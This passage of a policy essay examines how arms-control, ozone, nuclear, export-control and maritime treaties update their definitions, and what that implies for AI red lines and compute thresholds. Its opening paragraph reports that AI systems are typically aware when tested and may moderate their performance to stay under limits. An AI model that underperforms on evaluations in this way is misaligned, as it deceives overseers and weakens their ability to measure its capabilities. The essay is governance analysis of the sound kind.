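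A benchmark score is closer to what states worry about, but it can become useless sooner. If states had set a red line at 50% on FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025, models would have crossed it within 14 months, and the test can now barely distinguish leading models. A limit on time horizon would have similar problems. The interval for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours, so a government could have argued that the model was on either side of a 16-hour limit. METR also reports that AI systems are typically aware when they are being tested and may moderate their performance. A developer that wanted to stay below a limit would also have an incentive to hold down its model's performance.

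Definitions that describe a capability in words do not depend on one test, so they last longer, but people can disagree about whether a model has met them. Anthropic's safety policy, for example, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), progress must be at least twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and automation must plausibly be the cause.

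Early in November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. METR then published its study of the company, and Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's central estimate as roughly twice the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. So the evidence is compatible with both Anthropic's statement and Cotra's conclusion, even though the definition contains a number. Outsiders also cannot check much of the evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A treaty body would need access to such evidence before a faster voting procedure could help.

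A ban on conduct, such as the proposed red line on nuclear launch authority, goes out of date most slowly because its wording does not depend on how capable a model is. Changes in practice can still weaken it. As models take over longer tasks, officers may leave them more of the analysis that leads to a launch decision, until a human approves a recommendation that nobody has time to check. States would then have to decide what counts as giving up authority. That question may not arise soon, but it resembles the dispute over "law enforcement" more than the one over novichoks, so settling it could take years.

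## Giving a technical body power to change definitions

In most of the cases so far, governments took years to notice a gap in a definition, to agree on how to fill it, or to ratify what they had agreed. Treaty drafters can give some of this work to a smaller body of scientists or officials that keeps working between diplomatic conferences. The time saved depends on what that body may do without asking the states again.

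| Power of the body | How a definition changes | Stages this can shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Experts report a problem, and states decide whether to act | Noticing the gap and preparing a proposal |
| A proposal that stands unless states object | The body drafts the change, and states have until a deadline to block it | Proposal, agreement and legal effect |
| A binding decision | The body votes, and the result binds every party | Agreement and legal effect |

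Unlike an adviser, a delegated technical body can change a definition, within limits that the treaty sets. It cannot rewrite national laws, so countries still take as long as before to implement a change unless their own laws provide for automatic updates.

### Scientific advice

The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board consists of independent experts who advise the Director-General. The board recommended a working group on AI, and the Director-General set one up from 1 January 2025 (OPCW, 2025). The group had 15 members, according to the AiXist Consortium (2025), a campaign group. Its questions included what AI makes possible that was impossible before and which signs would reveal its misuse (OPCW, 2026). One of its four subgroups dealt with using AI to predict, synthesise and produce chemicals.

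CBW Events' *OPCW institutional documents* gives 3 March 2026 as the date of the final report, OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The experts therefore took 426 days, slightly longer than the parties took to decide on novichoks. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about 15-fold in 426 days. A long study can still explain how AI changes the making of poisons, but its description of what current models can do may be out of date by the time it is published.

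Scientific advice, however prompt, has no effect on a treaty's definitions until someone acts on it. In 2018 the board could recommend listing novichoks but could not formally propose it, so the change had to wait for a government to do so. A treaty could remove that wait by letting its scientific board submit proposals directly, with states still making the decision.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI covers a wider subject and is less connected to any rule. The Secretary-General recommended its 40 members, and the General Assembly appointed them early in 2026, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026). One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing country. The panel's first assessment, the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on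 AI* (United Nations, 2026), appeared in July, less than a year after the General Assembly agreed on the panel's terms.

That is fast for the UN, but the panel's reports are not allowed to be prescriptive. The panel could describe what a new model can do, but states would have to decide whether that crosses a red line. The United States, which has the most advanced AI companies, may also ignore the panel's findings. It has rejected the UN's wider effort on AI governance, arguing that centralised control would stifle innovation.

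Independent experts are also hard to find. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably a few hundred are critical to developing the most advanced models. A panel of 40 could recruit entirely from universities, but its members might know little about unreleased systems. If it recruited from the companies, it would include people with a financial interest in its advice. If members disclosed their interests and gave written reasons, outsiders could better judge the advice. A legal right to examine unreleased models would make university scientists more useful.

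### Adjustments under the Montreal Protocol

In 1987 governments agreed to cut the production and use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The science was still developing, so they included a quick way to tighten the limits. The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) lets the parties adopt "adjustments" to the production and consumption limits, their timing, and the figures for how much each substance damages the ozone layer.

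Expert panels assess the science, technology and economics at least every four years, and the parties must base any adjustment on such an assessment. The secretariat sends any proposed adjustment to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. The parties must try to reach consensus. If they cannot, two-thirds of those present and voting can adopt the adjustment, provided that they include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting. The adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it, starting six months after the UN notifies them unless the parties choose another date.

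The parties adopted their first adjustments in London on 29 June 1990, and these took effect on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). Another set, adopted in Vienna on 7 December 1995, took effect on 5 August 1996. In the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996), the six-month waiting period runs from the UN's notification, so it began about two months after adoption. With six months' notice before the meeting, the whole process takes about 14 months from proposal to legal effect, nearly six months less than the novichok change took.

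By 2018 the parties had adjusted the protocol seven times. The original text only required developed countries to halve their use of CFCs, the best-known ozone-destroying chemicals, by the end of the 1990s. Successive adjustments, which no parliament had to ratify, required a complete phase-out by January 1996, with exceptions for essential uses.

However, adjustments can apply only to substances that the protocol already controls. To add a new one, the parties must adopt an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. In 2016 they adopted one to add hydrofluorocarbons, which companies had used as substitutes for CFCs, and it entered into force in January 2019.

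An AI treaty with the same design could allow a limit on training compute to be lowered by vote. If developers then reached the same ability by using more compute after training, lowering that limit would not address the new method, and the parties would need an amendment to cover it. Drafters could avoid some of these amendments by listing several measures from the start, even if they set no limit on some of them yet.

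The power to bind a state against its vote weakens the principle that states choose their own obligations. Supporters usually reply that each government accepted the procedure when it joined, knew which substances it covered, and can still leave. The double majority also stops rich countries from imposing a schedule on poor ones, or the reverse. The protocol originally required the parties in favour to account for at least half of all consumption of the controlled substances. The parties later replaced this test with the double majority, in an amendment published by UNEP, the UN's environment programme. A similar test based on AI chips would probably give the United States a veto, which might persuade it to join but would also let it block any limit on its own companies.

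### A court that would not enforce later decisions

A vote at an international meeting can bind a government without changing what its courts enforce. In 1997 the parties adjusted the protocol to end developed countries' production and use of methyl bromide, a pesticide gas, by 2005, except for uses the parties agreed were critical. The United States asked to exempt about 10,000 tonnes for 2005. Two expert bodies reviewed the requests, but the parties deadlocked in November 2003 and had to hold an extra meeting the following March.

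At that meeting they allowed the United States 8,942 tonnes, of which up to 7,659 could be new production and imports. The rest had to come from existing stocks. They also agreed that countries should take available stocks into account when authorising use. The US Environmental Protection Agency then authorised the full 7,659 tonnes, although the country's stocks appeared to be at least as large as its whole allowance for the year. It also let users without a critical need draw on those stocks. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued.

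The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the challenge in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006). It held that the parties' decisions were political commitments rather than law, so it did not decide whether the agency had met the conditions. If the decisions were law, the judges reasoned, Congress would have either handed lawmaking to an international body or allowed treaty amendments without the president's signature and the Senate's consent. They imagined a fuel-saving treaty whose parties later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, and thought no one would say that this agreement had changed American law.

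The ruling leaves more room for delegation than this example suggests. Both sides agreed that the disputed exemption decisions were not adjustments. Congress had defined the protocol in the Clean Air Act to include adjustments, so adjustments have a basis in American law that the exemption decisions lacked. The court did not rule on whether Congress may accept future adjustments in advance.

In a separate opinion, Judge Edwards emphasised that the parties had filled a gap in the protocol, which contained no detailed conditions for exemptions, rather than interpreted an unclear term. An American court might therefore give more weight to an agreed interpretation of a word already in a treaty. A drafter who wants a technical body's decisions to count in court should put the criteria in the treaty and ask the body to apply them.

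Legislatures can also limit automatic updates. When Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to phase out methyl bromide, it tied the phaseout to the Montreal Protocol's schedule as it stood on 21 October 1998 and forbade anything stricter. A tighter schedule adopted later would have bound the United States internationally, but the agency could not have used Congress's provision to enforce it.

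### The atomic energy agency's deadline for reactor designs

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear facilities to check that states do not divert material to weapons. Iran's inspection agreement requires it to give the agency the design of a new facility "as early as possible before nuclear material is introduced". For about 22 years, the agency accepted designs as late as 180 days before the material arrived, so a government could almost finish building a plant before telling the agency about it.

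After inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret nuclear programme in 1991, the agency's Board of Governors, which represents 35 states, reconsidered the deadline. In 1992 it decided that states should submit preliminary designs as soon as they decide to build a facility or authorise its construction. The Board did this without changing the words of the inspection agreements, by changing a rule known as Code 3.1 in the technical arrangements that accompany them.

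Each state still had to accept the new rule in its own arrangement with the agency. Iran did so in February 2003, about 11 years after the Board's decision. In March 2007 it announced it would return to the 180-day rule. It then failed to provide updated designs for a reactor at Arak, or any designs for a planned power plant at Darkhovin.

The IAEA's *Statement by the Legal Adviser* (2009) concluded that Iran could not change the arrangement on its own and was acting inconsistently with it. But the adviser found it difficult to call this a breach of the inspection agreement. For 22 years the agency had accepted that the old deadline satisfied the same wording in the agreement, so Iran could argue that it still did. Iran's refusal to let inspectors check the design at Arak was a clearer violation because the agreement itself gives the agency that right.

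The Board saved time by avoiding an amendment, but it did not produce one rule for all states. In 2009, 17 years after its decision, more than 60 states with little nuclear material were still not bound by a similar provision. The Board had also left states free to return to the old reading. A treaty on AI could prevent this by requiring states to follow the technical body's latest published rule.

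### The European Commission and the AI Act

Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act already lets the European Commission, the Union's executive, change the Act's compute threshold for systemic risk, currently 10^25 floating-point operations. The Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators when better algorithms or hardware make the threshold outdated.

The Commission must first consult experts from the member states. Once it adopts a change, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. If neither objects, the change takes effect. Either can also withdraw the Commission's power, which runs for five years from August 2024 before it comes up for renewal. Because the AI Act applies directly in every member state, no national parliament has to adopt the new number. The Commission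 can thus also shorten the domestic stage, which the ozone treaty's parties could not do in the United States without help from Congress.

The Commission can also leave the general limit unchanged and designate a single model below 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk, including after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. A company whose model exceeds the limit may argue that the model does not pose such a risk.

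So far, the Commission has clarified the law mainly through guidelines. It published guidelines on prohibited AI practices on 4 February 2025, two days after the bans began to apply, and on the definition of an AI system on 6 February. On 18 July it issued guidelines for general-purpose models, less than three months after opening a consultation on them. These introduced 10^23 training operations as a sign that a model counts as general-purpose, and explained when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on legal duties of its own. They left the 10^25 limit unchanged.

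The Commission can issue guidelines quickly because they bind only the Commission, and only partly. A company can challenge the Commission's reading, and the Court of Justice of the European Union has the final say.

The Union also asked independent experts to draft a Code of Practice, which sets out how developers should assess risks such as loss of control over a model. Bruun and colleagues report that the drafting took a year of consultation with companies and others. Most leading Western developers had signed the code by January 2026, but Meta refused, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and no Chinese company signed. The experts could fill in details that legislators had left open, but companies could choose whether to follow the code because it is voluntary.

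An arms control treaty could copy the Commission's limited power and the deadline for objections, but the institutions that make the system work would be much harder to copy. Companies can challenge the Commission in court, and an elected parliament can stop it. A technical body under a treaty would normally answer only to governments, some of which own or protect the companies it regulates.

### The draft agreement on superintelligence

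The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would go further. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states that enforces these limits:

| What the draft limits | Threshold | Rule above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | 10^24 operations | Banned |
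| Further training of a model that already exists | 10^23 operations | Banned |
| Training that needs supervision | 10^22 operations | Approval and monitoring required |
| A group of AI chips | Equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips | Only in declared, monitored facilities |

A Coalition Technical Body would supervise the limits and test models trained below them, so the officials who see new abilities first could also propose new thresholds. If waiting would pose a security risk, the draft would allow the body's Director-General to immediately change the training thresholds, the maximum size of unmonitored chip groups and the boundaries of restricted research. Each change would lapse after 30 days unless an Executive Council approved it. At the current doubling time, the length of tasks AI can complete grows by only about a fifth in 30 days.

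The Council would initially consist of the United States and China. It would decide by consensus, and either member could veto any decision of the technical body. The draft is less clear about non-urgent changes. The technical body proposes them under one article but can make them itself, subject to veto, under another, so a change might or might not take effect if the two countries neither approved nor vetoed it.

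The thresholds also depend on each other. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 chips would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. If the Director-General lowered the threshold for banning new training to 10^23 operations, somebody could exceed it with 16 unmonitored chips in about 73 days. The number of chips permitted without monitoring would probably have to fall too, which would bring more owners under inspection. Changing one threshold can thus affect people who had no part in the original agreement.

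Other states would have little say. They could recommend amendments, which the Council would not have to adopt, and attend a review conference every three years. They could also complain about how another party was applying the agreement, but the Council would settle the dispute. Amendments to the treaty's main text would take effect once the United States and China agreed.

A state could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would have to remove or disable its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment. The coalition could still use sanctions, or force as a last resort, if the state later tried to build superintelligence. Under the Montreal Protocol, every party can vote on adjustments, and only certain measures can be adjusted. The draft would instead give two governments power over all the rules and make it hard for other states to leave.

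Scher and colleagues argue that this reflects where AI is being developed and that a small Council can act quickly. But dominance by a few states can also prevent a treaty from being agreed. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy. Research reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) suggests that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American nuclear dominance. China might not make that objection to a Council on which it has a veto, but India, the European Union or the Gulf states could. The draft allows the Council to admit more members, although each new member with a veto would slow agreement.

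Companies could use the same veto by lobbying. An American or Chinese developer that disliked a lower threshold would only have to persuade its own government to let the change expire. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues present consensus as protection against pressure to relax the rules, but requiring consensus also blocks attempts to tighten them. An unchanged compute limit gets weaker as training methods improve. They cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued, the technical body would have to cut the limit from 10^24 to about 3.3 × 10^23 after one year to keep the same abilities out of reach. The draft also restricts research on better training methods, which should slow the decline if states can enforce the restriction.

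An emergency reduction could instead stay in force for a year unless a two-thirds majority of a larger council voted to cancel it. States could still override the technical body, but one government could not stop it by doing nothing. To limit mistakes, the treaty could bar the Director-General from cutting a threshold more than tenfold in that year and require published reasons that other scientists could check. The United States and China would be less likely to accept this than a veto, so drafters may have to choose between a faster procedure and the participation of the states the treaty most needs to restrain.

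American courts would be another obstacle. After the methyl bromide case, a new threshold from the Director-General would probably not bind a company in the United States unless Congress had provided for it. Even then, a company could argue that Congress had unconstitutionally given away its power to make law. Congress could reduce that risk by authorising a US agency to adopt the international threshold as an emergency rule. The legal change would then be made by an American official, who could refuse to make it.

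## Deciding between conferences

Governments that do not want to hand definitions to a technical body can still settle them faster by deciding some questions between regular conferences. A question that comes up just after an annual conference waits almost a year for the next one, and under the Biological Weapons Convention the wait can be almost five years. If questions arise evenly through the year, the average wait for an annual conference is six months. At the current rate, the length of tasks AI can complete triples in that time.

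### Four ways to decide sooner

| Tool | Legal weight of the result | Can one state block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Standing council | Set by the treaty, from a recommendation to a binding decision | Not if the council can vote |
| Special session of the conference | Same as at a regular session | Only if the conference needs consensus |
| Working group | A recommendation, unless the conference has given the group power to decide | Usually, because most groups work by consensus |
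| Silence procedure | Same as if the body had adopted the text at a meeting | Yes, by objecting before the deadline |

A standing council is a smaller group of member states that meets throughout the year. The OPCW's Executive Council can vote, so no single member can block a decision, but if any party objects to its recommendation on the chemical lists, the matter goes to the full conference. The Arms Trade Treaty (ATT), a 2013 agreement on international arms transfers, has only a Management Committee, which oversees finances and the secretariat (ATT Management Committee, 2026).

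A special session brings all the parties together before the next regular conference. The OPCW voted on identifying chemical attackers at such a session in June 2018. The ATT Conference of States Parties' *Rules of Procedure* (2015) make a special session hard to call. A state must request it at least 45 days ahead, and two-thirds of the parties must support the request within 15 days of receiving it. A substantive decision then needs only half the parties present, and two-thirds of those voting can adopt it if consensus fails.

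The treaty had 118 parties in August 2026, according to the ATT Secretariat's *Final Report* (2026). Calling an extraordinary meeting would therefore take 79 of them, but if only 59 came and all voted, 40 could adopt a decision. Reaching Critical Will's *Extraordinary Meeting of the Arms Trade Treaty* records one such meeting, in February 2016, which dealt with budgets and the secretariat.

A conference can also let a working group decide for it. The Arms Trade Treaty's *Subsidiary bodies* explains that the conference chooses the mandate, membership and duration of any group it creates. In practice, governments tend to keep the decision for themselves and ask these groups for proposals, as they did with the working group on biological weapons.

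Under the silence procedure, the chair or secretariat circulates a text, and the members adopt it if nobody objects by a deadline. This saves the time and cost of a meeting. A government also cannot delay a decision by failing to send its delegates instructions, because it must object to block the text. But objecting is easy, and a ministry that has not had time to study a text may object to be safe.

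States mostly use the silence procedure for administrative matters. Proposed terms for the ATT Voluntary Trust Fund (2026) would allow it for filling empty committee seats. Draft rules for another treaty conference (United Nations, 2025) would allow it for urgent decisions, such as those on budgets, when extraordinary circumstances prevent a normal meeting. Using it to change what a treaty prohibits would go much further than either.

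### The Wassenaar calendar

The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, is a group of 42 states that coordinate their export controls on weapons and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military applications. Its members include the United States, Russia and India but not China, which has never applied, according to a diplomat quoted in The Star's *Wassenaar Arrangement* (2026). The members keep one list of military equipment and another of dual-use items. Listed items can still be exported, but the exporter should need a government licence, and each government decides whether to grant one.

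Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement revise its control lists every year at a plenary meeting in Vienna, usually in December. They decide by consensus, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*. Proposals are due by March, so one that meets the deadline can be adopted within about nine months. If someone notices a problem in April, the proposal has to wait for the next round, and the change takes about 20 months.

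The arrangement is not a treaty, so a new entry has no legal force until governments put it into their own rules. This makes agreement easier, since a government that dislikes an entry can decline to apply it. It also makes the plenary's date a poor guide to when exporters have to comply.

Most of the yearly changes are narrow. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) lists clearer entries on lasers, cameras and parachutes, among other items. The members also kept definitions current by removing certain temperature sensors and underwater vision systems that no longer had military significance.

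### Four years to repair "intrusion software"

During the Arab Spring, activists found that repressive governments were spying on dissidents with surveillance software bought from Western companies. Britain and France negotiated a new Wassenaar control on such products, and the members adopted it in December 2013.

*Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018) reports that the members defined intrusion software as software designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protections. The software also had to either extract data or change how a program runs so that the program would carry out instructions from outside. The members controlled products that operate or communicate with intrusion software, and technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself.

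Experts involved in the negotiations told Just Security that they intended this two-step structure to restrict commercial surveillance systems such as FinFisher, which its maker marketed to secret police, without restricting exploits. Exploits are pieces of code that take advantage of a flaw in other software, and security researchers write and share them to show that a flaw is real and needs fixing.

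But the control on development technology brought much of this work back under export control. A researcher could send a colleague abroad an exploit, which was not a controlled item, but might need a licence to explain how to build it. The security companies Symantec and FireEye also complained that the definition covered ordinary protective products, because these too modify how other programs run.

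The US Commerce Department made matters worse in 2015 by proposing rules to apply the control that would have required licences for commercial tools that companies use to test their own networks, and potentially for any exploit sent abroad or shared with a foreign national. A licence can take months, as Harley Geiger of the security company Rapid7 pointed out in Associated Press' *US fails to renegotiate arms control rule for hacking tools* (2016), and someone trying to fix a flaw that attackers are already using cannot wait that long.

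After many objections, the department withdrew the proposal. In March 2016 the US government announced that it would try to have the control deleted, and Learn Export Compliance's *Cyber surveillance export control reform in the United States update* adds that it refused to apply the 2013 version. The government took technical experts from the security industry to the talks, but that December it failed to persuade the other 40 members. SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Industry Remains Concerned Over Wassenaar Arrangement* reports that they agreed only to minor wording changes.

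The members revised the control in December 2017, four years after they adopted it and 21 months after the American announcement. They narrowed the part on products to software specially designed for the "command and control" of intrusion software, and exempted updates that a system's owner or operator has authorised. They also exempted technology that people exchange to disclose flaws or respond to attacks. Hinck considered these improvements real but incomplete, because the broad definition of intrusion software remained and could still cover legitimate security tools used for other purposes.

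In the meantime, the European Union had the control on its own list from 2015, while the United States had no such control in force. Israel is not a Wassenaar member, but its law adopts the group's controls automatically. In early 2016, Israel tried to define intrusion software more precisely but changed course within months.

The yearly calendar helped governments respond to a new kind of product, but the definition they wrote was flawed. The researchers who understood the problem best saw a public proposal only after the international text was settled. By then, changing the text required consensus, so any member content with the wording could block a correction. Speed was only one cause. Attackers and defenders use much of the same code, and the same officials might have written the same definition with another year. A few weeks of public comment before the vote would probably have helped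 more than the extra time.

Drafters could also make a new definition expire after a year unless members renew it. A government that wanted to keep a bad definition would then need other members to agree to renew it. But where decisions require consensus, one state could end a good definition by blocking its renewal, so an expiry date works better where members can vote.

### Going ahead without Russia

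Since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it has used its veto to block several additions to the Wassenaar lists. The other members cannot easily remove Russia, since it would not vote for its own expulsion, as a report described by WorldECR (2024) notes. The report attributes slow decisions to the need for unanimity and to holding only one plenary a year. The members still agreed on the 2025 changes, but they have struggled most with new technologies.

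Some Wassenaar members have therefore adopted the blocked controls on their own. In September 2024 the United States created a licence exception for exports to countries with equivalent controls on certain emerging technologies, which rewards governments for matching American rules. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* counted eleven like-minded countries that had introduced or announced such controls: Japan, Australia and nine in Europe.

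In Europe, this at first led France, Germany, the Netherlands and at least four other EU members to write separate national lists. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* warns that these lists may differ in wording, legal form and coverage. As a partial remedy, EU law lets one member state require licences for items on another's list, as Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) explains.

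The EU then restored a common list. In May 2025 the member states told the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments to control additional items, according to a European Commission legal act (2025). The Commission used its delegated power over the EU's dual-use list to add the items that year, making a proposal that Russia had blocked in a voluntary group binding law in 27 countries.

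The latest update followed in September 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reports that it covers advanced computing chips and equipment for making them, and again includes extra commitments alongside the decisions of Wassenaar and two other export-control groups. The European Parliament and the Council then had two months to object. The Commission's regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 19 November, according to AEB's *Check your material master*. That was 350 days after the end of the 2025 Wassenaar plenary. The next plenary is due in December 2026, so European exporters received the 2025 list just as members were preparing to revise it.

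SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* describes a growing number of states acting in this way on items first discussed at Wassenaar, so the group's technical work remains useful even when the group cannot adopt the results. The method suits export controls because every government already decides what may leave its own territory. It would work less well for a red line on developing an AI system. Like-minded states could agree on a definition in a month, but a developer in the country that objected could ignore it unless the developer relied on those states for chips or other supplies.

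### The Arms Trade Treaty's unchanged list

The parties to the Arms Trade Treaty have never updated its list of weapons, although the treaty has the voting rule that Wassenaar lacks and its conference also meets every year. Article 2 of the United Nations' *The Arms Trade Treaty* (2013) lists eight categories: tanks, armoured vehicles, large artillery, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships, missiles and their launchers, and small arms. The first seven follow the UN Register of Conventional Arms, a reporting system that dates from 1991.

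Each party writes its own definitions of these categories. For the seven larger ones, a national definition must cover at least what the UN Register described when the treaty entered into force in December 2014. Expanding the Register later does not change this minimum, so states have a stable obligation, but it is tied to an ageing document.

In *ATT Scope*, a statement for the campaign group Control Arms, Linney (2026) told the Arms Trade Treaty's working group in March that new weapons were outpacing the treaty's list of covered weapons. Autonomous weapons, some uncrewed systems and directed-energy weapons such as lasers may fall outside the list, depending on how each state interprets the categories. The original list also left out grenades and small mortars.

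The UN Register itself has the same problem. The ATT Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation's *Chair's Report to CSP12* (2026) relays a British account of recent expert talks on the Register. The experts reaffirmed that an uncrewed system belongs in a category if it meets that category's definition. But small uncrewed vessels with advanced capabilities fall below the thresholds for warships, and the talks produced no concrete outcome.

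Several delegations to the treaty's working group wanted a small informal group to examine scope and national control lists. Others worried about its cost and mandate, and about whether it would duplicate existing work. The chair proposed postponing the question. In August 2026 the conference asked the working group to continue discussing scope and to consider whether an informal group would be useful. Control Arms (2026) had warned beforehand that calls for "continued dialogue" without decisions would leave the agenda broader but without direction.

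This result did not require a veto. Many parties still lack a complete control list, and some told the working group that small arms and spare parts matter more to them than new technology. According to Control Arms, only 53 parties regulate exports of parts and components, although the treaty requires all of them to do so. A longer list of weapons would give governments that already fall short more obligations they cannot yet meet.

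The conference's power over definitions is also uncertain. Under Article 17, it shall "consider and decide" the secretariat's tasks and budget, but only "consider" issues of interpretation. A state that lost a vote on the meaning of "warship" could argue that the conference had no authority to settle the question.

Parties to the treaty that want a current list of weapons can copy an existing one. In *General Debate Statement*, Molnár (2026), the head of the Wassenaar secretariat, offered the August conference his group's list of military equipment as a template. The list has 22 categories and is updated yearly. States can adopt it without changing the treaty, which already encourages them to cover the broadest range of weapons, but a state that adopts the list voluntarily can also stop using it.

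### What a decision within weeks would need

To settle a definition within weeks, an AI agreement's council would need to meet often and have a quorum (a minimum number of members present) that no single state could prevent by staying away. Russia halted the New START commission by calling off a session, which no quorum rule could have prevented because the commission had only two members. A larger council could act with two-thirds of its members present and give the others a few days to vote in writing. If the United States or China stayed away, though, a valid decision might have no effect on the most advanced models.

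The secretariat would need to be able to draft and formally propose a text, which the OPCW's staff could not do in 2018. It could prepare wording in advance for foreseeable disputes, such as whether an engineer who approves a model's work in batches has given explicit authorisation. It should also have outside researchers test each draft against real cases, including legitimate work that the drafters do not want to restrict, because the intrusion software control failed on such cases.

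The council would also need evaluation results before a model's release. METR recorded its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 before the release, with 47 days remaining. If a treaty body had received them that day, the Arms Trade Treaty's 45-day rule would have allowed a special session two days before the release. A council that could meet at a week's notice would have had 40 days to decide. Developers would also have to report on models they intend to keep for internal use. The secretariat would have to protect the results, since a detailed account of a model's hacking methods could help attackers.

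Finally, the members would have to decide in advance what a developer may do while they deliberate. If disputed work can continue, the developer's government benefits from every postponed meeting, as the United States did when it tested THAAD during the talks on theatre defences. If the work must stop, a rival can raise a weak complaint just to delay the developer. A 30-day pause that ends unless the council votes to extend it would limit both kinds of abuse.

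Governments already use a similar approach at home. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued new export restrictions on advanced AI chips as an interim rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The restrictions took effect on publication, and the public had 60 days to comment. The department could act this quickly because it already had the legal authority. A treaty council would have such authority only if states had granted it when they joined.

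## Tacit acceptance and provisional application

Treaty amendments rarely take effect as quickly as those chip restrictions did, but two legal tools can shorten the wait after a text is agreed. Tacit acceptance counts silence as consent, and provisional application lets states begin to apply a text before it formally enters into force.

Tacit acceptance and provisional application don't help states that cannot agree on a text, so they would not have produced agreement on the autonomous weapons protocol. They also add little to an agreed interpretation, which usually needs no ratification. They matter for amendments, new protocols and the first definitions in a new treaty. AI red lines would have to begin with a new treaty or protocol.

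### From express to tacit acceptance at sea

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), a UN agency, is responsible for more than 50 shipping treaties. Amendments to the early ones usually took effect only after two-thirds of the parties had formally accepted them. According to IMO's *Conventions*, an amendment therefore normally needed more acceptances than the original treaty had needed to enter into force.

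The 1960 convention on the safety of life at sea, known as SOLAS, entered into force in 1965. Governments adopted amendments to it in 1966, 1967, 1968, 1969, 1971 and 1973, but none received enough acceptances to take effect. A government that did nothing counted against an amendment, so amendments could fail even if nobody opposed them. In 1974 states instead adopted a new convention that included all six sets of amendments.

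The 1974 convention made silence count as acceptance instead of refusal for amendments to most of the technical annexes. Such an amendment is accepted two years after governments receive it, unless more than a third of them object or the objectors own at least half of the world's merchant shipping by tonnage. IMO's Maritime Safety Committee can set a different period of at least one year. Amendments now generally enter into force within 18 to 24 months.

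The new rule clearly saved time. The first of the early amendments had already waited eight years when states replaced the convention, although some of them might eventually have succeeded. Shipping was also a favourable case, because ships call at ports all over the world, so most governments want the same rules for lifeboats and radios and few have a reason to object. Governments competing to build the strongest AI would have more reason to object.

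Even the shipping timetable would be slow for AI. At the current rate, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow 32-fold in 18 months and about 100-fold in two years. An AI treaty could use a shorter period, because a developer can stop a training run much faster than a shipowner can refit a vessel. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, have 90 days to object. Drafters would do better to copy the IMO's high threshold for objections, which prevents one government from holding up the others.

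### What Article 25 allows

Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets states provisionally apply a treaty, or part of one, before it enters into force if the treaty provides for this or the negotiating states have agreed to it in some other way. The article leaves many details open. The International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, addressed them in its *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties* (2021), which is not binding. The UN General Assembly welcomed the guide in *A/RES/76/113* but stressed that provisional application is voluntary.

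States can choose to start provisional application on signature, on a fixed date, when a state sends a notification, or when an international organisation adopts a decision. If the treaty does not provide for provisional application, a conference can agree to it by resolution. A single state can also declare that it will apply the treaty early, but the International Law Commission considers this effective only if the other states expressly accept it.

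Unless the states decide otherwise, a provisionally applied text is legally binding between the states that have agreed to apply it, and between them and any states for which it is already in force. A state that breaches it is responsible under international law and cannot use its own legislation as an excuse. States that have not agreed to provisional application keep their existing rights and duties.

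Provisional application ends for a state when the text enters into force for it. A state can also end it by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party. The Commission decided against a general notice period, so unless the states have agreed on one, an exit may take effect as soon as the others receive the notification. The departing state remains responsible for earlier breaches. If one state seriously breaks the text, another can stop applying it with that state and keep applying it with the rest.

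### Tanks, chemical weapons and carbon dioxide

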